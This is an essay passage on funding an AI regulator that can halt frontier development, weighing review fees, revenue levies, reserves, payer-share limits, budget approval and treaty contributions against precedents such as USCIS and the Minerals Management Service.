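Fee income at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the federal agency that handles green cards and citizenship applications, fell quickly in 2020 as applications dropped sharply during the pandemic. CBS News' *Standoff over emergency funding leaves 13,400 immigration workers facing furlough* reported that USCIS was less than a month from putting nearly 70 percent of its staff on unpaid leave unless Congress provided emergency funding. The agency had postponed interviews, fingerprinting and citizenship ceremonies that spring.

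The crisis was milder than USCIS had feared. In testimony to the House that July, Dalal-Dheini (2020) said revenue had recovered enough that the agency might end the year with a surplus. USCIS eventually called off the furloughs, although the House and Senate had still not agreed on a rescue, according to CBS News. Critics disputed the agency's claim that the pandemic alone had caused its troubles.

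Even so, the agency spent months planning to lose most of its staff and asking Congress for help. An AI regulator in that position would be asking for help while the companies it had just stopped lobbied against providing it.

### What to charge for

An advantage of review fees is that income grows with the work. A developer that submits six models pays more than one that submits two, so the authority can hire people to examine the extra models. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a version for independent verification organizations in which each company would pay a fee based on the expected workload, including how many families of models it has and how complex they are to assess. The law would require payment in advance, so the fund would keep the money it had already collected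 if development were halted. A halt could still reduce the next year's fees, because there would be fewer models to assess.

An annual fee is simpler and steadier, but $40 million would be trivial for the largest developer and could ruin a small one. It also matters whether a halted developer still owes the fee. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry in which developers would have to register their most advanced models and commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered. Suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch", because buyers would have to stop using the model. If a suspended model no longer owed a fee, the authority would lose money every time it used the switch. The law could avoid this by making the fee due for the whole year, whatever happened to the registration.

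Revenue is a fairer base for fees, since the companies that earn most from AI pay most. But a laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers would pay nothing, and someone would have to decide how much of Google's revenue comes from AI.

The $20 million loss in the table also understates how much income from the revenue levy the authority would give up by ordering a halt. The authority would compare its income during the halt with what it would have collected if developers had released their new models. If those models would have raised revenue by half, the levy would have brought in $300 million over the six months, compared with $180 million during the halt, a loss of $120 million. Basing each year's levy on the previous year's revenue would only delay this loss.

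A government can care about such revenue even when the regulator doesn't keep it. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Minerals Management Service both oversaw the safety of offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it, most of which went to the Treasury. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes Bob Graham, co-chairman of the commission that investigated the spill, as saying the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety".

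The oil spill commission wanted a separate safety agency, and Business Alabama's *Oil Spill Panel Unloads* reports that the commission proposed to fund it with higher drilling fees. This would have separated safety decisions from the collection of government revenue. But the new agency could have lost fees whenever it halted drilling, and the government had halted deepwater drilling for several months after the spill.

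*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on the AI sector would provide steady revenue for oversight. That revenue would be much less steady during a halt. If the tax also paid for other public services, the whole government would have a financial reason to keep developers working.

Thomas proposes a levy on computing with a minimum and a maximum. He sets both as percentages of spending, so the dollar amounts would fall if spending fell. Suppose the maximum is 0.3 percent and the body charges 0.2 percent on $200 billion of spending, which raises $400 million. If a halt cut spending to $150 billion, the body could still raise $400 million by charging about 0.27 percent. If spending fell to $100 billion, even the maximum would raise only $300 million. A minimum set in dollars would be safer.

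Spending on computing might not fall that quickly, because developers commit to it years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. During a halt, a developer would still owe much of the money it had committed, even if its computers were idle.

The authority would lose the least revenue by halting a developer if its total fee income were fixed. The law would set the total and divide it among developers, perhaps by their previous year's revenue. The main argument against this is that legislators would have to guess what oversight will cost in a field that changes every few months. The authority could adjust the total for inflation and extra workload, as the FDA does, provided that its own orders could not reduce it.

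A fixed total would also make the remaining developers pay more if one closed. If five developers each owed $80 million and one closed, the other four would each owe $100 million. They would probably not object much, since losing a competitor is worth far more to them than the extra $20 million. The fixed total suits a halt authority best of all these bases, because legislators can correct a bad guess in the next budget.

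### Budgets and reserves that outlast a halt

A halt authority with a yearly budget could easily have to ask for money during a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, for example, the government would have to renew a final halt order every 90 days, and some of those renewals could coincide with a budget vote. A multi-year budget would separate the two decisions. It would also help with hiring, since engineers are more likely to leave a well-paid job for a post that will still exist in two years.

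Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this idea to a small independent body that would publicly judge AI companies' answers about who can stop their systems. They want its funders to commit two years of funding before it publishes its first judgment. The case for committing funds early is stronger for a regulator that can halt development, which this body could not do.

One objection to a long budget is that it protects bad regulators as well as good ones. A newly elected legislature could do little about a wasteful authority until the budget ran out. Congress could still cut the funding by passing a new law, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but that is harder than declining to renew a budget.

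Long-term funding also offers less protection as its end approaches. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and cannot take it back. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so it has more reason to worry about Meta's reaction as the balance falls. A legislature could avoid this by approving the authority's budget three years ahead every year, so that the authority always knows its income for at least the next two years.

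A reserve would help with the kind of sudden loss that USCIS feared. The FDA's reserve for drug review can be up to 14 weeks of spending, which would be $108 million for an authority with a budget of $400 million. That would cover the lost fees from ten reviews, but only about half of the $200 million that the authority would lose if annual fees lapsed too. FINRA tries to keep at least a year's spending, which here would cover two losses of that size.

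A regulator with a reserve would still lose income in a halt, but its officials would probably give that loss less weight because they would know they could pay their staff. The drawback is that developers would ask for refunds of unspent money, and legislators might find other uses for it.

Building a reserve out of ordinary fees would also be slow. If the authority added 5 percent to its fees, it would collect an extra $20 million a year and need ten years to save $200 million. A legislature that wanted the authority to be able to act in its first year would have to fund the reserve at the start, or make developers do so.

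The reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for extra work, such as repeating a test or responding to an incident. Published criteria would determine when the fund could release the money, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto it. A halt would create extra work and reduce fee income at the same time, so a halt authority would need a reserve to cover both. The ban on vetoes would be useful for both purposes, because if the authority needed someone's permission to spend its reserve during a halt, the halted companies could lobby for a refusal.

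### Limits on each payer's share

It would be hard for an AI regulator to avoid depending on one large payer, as the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on Washington Mutual, because the industry has so few leading companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor should supply more than 20 percent of their independent body's money. With five developers, that works only if they all pay exactly the same amount. If one closed or merged with another, the remaining four could supply at most 80 percent of the money.

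A strict limit would also be unfair. If one developer earned half of the industry's revenue, a 20 percent limit would give it a large discount, and smaller companies or taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose also charging asset owners, such as pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. This would add many payers, but many of them hold shares in the companies that a halt would stop. The regulator would be less exposed to pressure from any one developer but would still face pressure from AI investors.

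Adding public money spreads the risk better, because taxpayers share fewer interests with developers than developers share with each other. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees oversee and review its research so that neither funder controls the findings. If taxpayers paid half of a halt authority's budget, each of five equal developers would pay 10 percent. But a halt that stopped all five would still affect half of the authority's income at once, so limiting each developer's share can't replace a charge that continues during a halt.

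A private regulator would have more to lose than a public authority from halting the companies that pay it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete to meet government-set goals. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better methods than a government could develop. But a private regulator with three AI developers as clients might put itself out of business by concluding that all three should stop.

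### Collecting the money and approving the budget

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a team of supervisors inside each AI laboratory, with the power to stop very large training runs, some releases, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. All participating laboratories would pay for the teams through a pooled fund. The arrangement would begin as a contract, which a willing laboratory could sign without waiting for a new law. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. That laboratory would presumably also stop paying into the fund.

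A legal duty to pay on a fixed date would prevent a developer from withholding money in protest. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to allow enforcement against companies that don't pay, as it does for the PCAOB's levy. Hadfield's registry could also help if buyers had to check that a model's developer had paid.

Automatic collection prevents developers from withholding payment to object to waste or a mistaken bill. They would need a quick appeal, and could be required to pay first and get a refund if they win. Payment in advance also matters because a long halt might bankrupt a small developer, leaving the authority to compete with other creditors for unpaid fees.

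Someone outside the authority should approve its budget, because an authority that set its own fees could raise them to punish a developer or to grow. A board with industry members would know what testing costs, but it would give the payers a vote on the budget. Legislators answer to the public, but halted companies can lobby them. Kalkar and colleagues would have a publicly accountable body approve both the budget and the fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. They would also have outside auditors check the fund's accounts every year and publish the results.

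Approving the authority's budget on a fixed calendar, years ahead, helps protect it from cuts while a halt is in force. Forbidding cuts during a halt would give similar protection, but an authority that expected a cut could then prolong the halt to avoid it.

### Paying an authority to halt

Funding could also make an authority too strict. Suppose it earned a bonus of *B* for every halt, perhaps by charging developers for the investigation that follows. It would then halt development when *p* × *H* was greater than *C* − *w* × *B*. With a bonus of $200 million and the same numbers as before, the threshold would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. At a 0.6 percent chance of catastrophe, the authority would impose a halt costing $100 billion to prevent an expected harm of $60 billion.

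Review fees can cause a milder form of this problem. If a developer has to resubmit a halted model, the authority earns another $10 million for reviewing the repairs, which gives it a reason to find faults in individual models. It also has a reason to avoid ordering a general halt, which would leave it with nothing to review. The fee could therefore make the authority too strict about small dangers and too lenient about the largest ones.

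The simplest protection is to keep the authority's income the same whether or not it halts a model, and to send any fines to the Treasury. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same principle to assessors, whom they would pay for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a better reason to assess each risk strictly, because they would lose their own money if something went wrong. If no insurer would cover a model, the developer could not legally release it.

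This would probably work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion at stake covers a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. It would expect to lose $200 million and might sell the insurance for $300 million, but the expected harm to the public would be $100 billion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also says that payment by insurers or regulators deserves attention, because both have more reason than developers to want accurate assessments. But it finds little evidence about how well the alternatives work and does not yet recommend any of them.

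### Who pays when a halt lasts for years

If the authority relied on review fees and annual fees, and both lapsed during a two-year halt, it would lose $800 million, its entire income for the period. No realistic reserve would cover that loss. Even a levy on developers' revenue would bring in less as their existing models became outdated.

Legislators could require developers to keep paying during a halt. Developers would still earn money from their existing models and would want the authority to have enough staff to examine their repairs. But companies would resent paying a body that forbade their main business, and some might fail. The longer the halt lasted, the more persuasive their objections to paying would sound to legislators.

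Taxpayers could take over instead, since the whole public benefits from preventing a catastrophe. Replacing all $200 million of the authority's income for six months would add only 0.2 percent to the $100 billion that the halt itself costs society in the example.

But if the public money depended on a new vote, opponents could effectively end the halt by blocking the money needed to enforce it. The law could instead direct the Treasury in advance to make up any shortfall caused by a halt. The payment should be automatic so that no official could stop it by declining to request it, as is possible with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. Developers could then pay the fixed charge for the first year or so, and the Treasury could cover what they could no longer afford.

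A permanent ban raises the same problem. The regulator that ControlAI proposes, for example, would depend on fees from the industry it restricted. That could work as long as plenty of permitted activity remained, but each stricter limit would leave less activity to charge for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would fund a regulator without any money from AI developers. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, possibly for decades, and create an international body to track AI chips and verify compliance. The members of the body's executive council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for it through compulsory contributions. Because these contributions would not depend on AI companies' activity, the body would lose no funding by keeping the ban in place.

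But it would have fewer payers than any of the domestic proposals. Governments have paid the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors late, and could do the same here. The council could set each member's share and adopt the budget only by consensus, so either country could block a larger budget even if inspectors found they needed more people. Adding members would spread the cost, but each new member would also get a veto.
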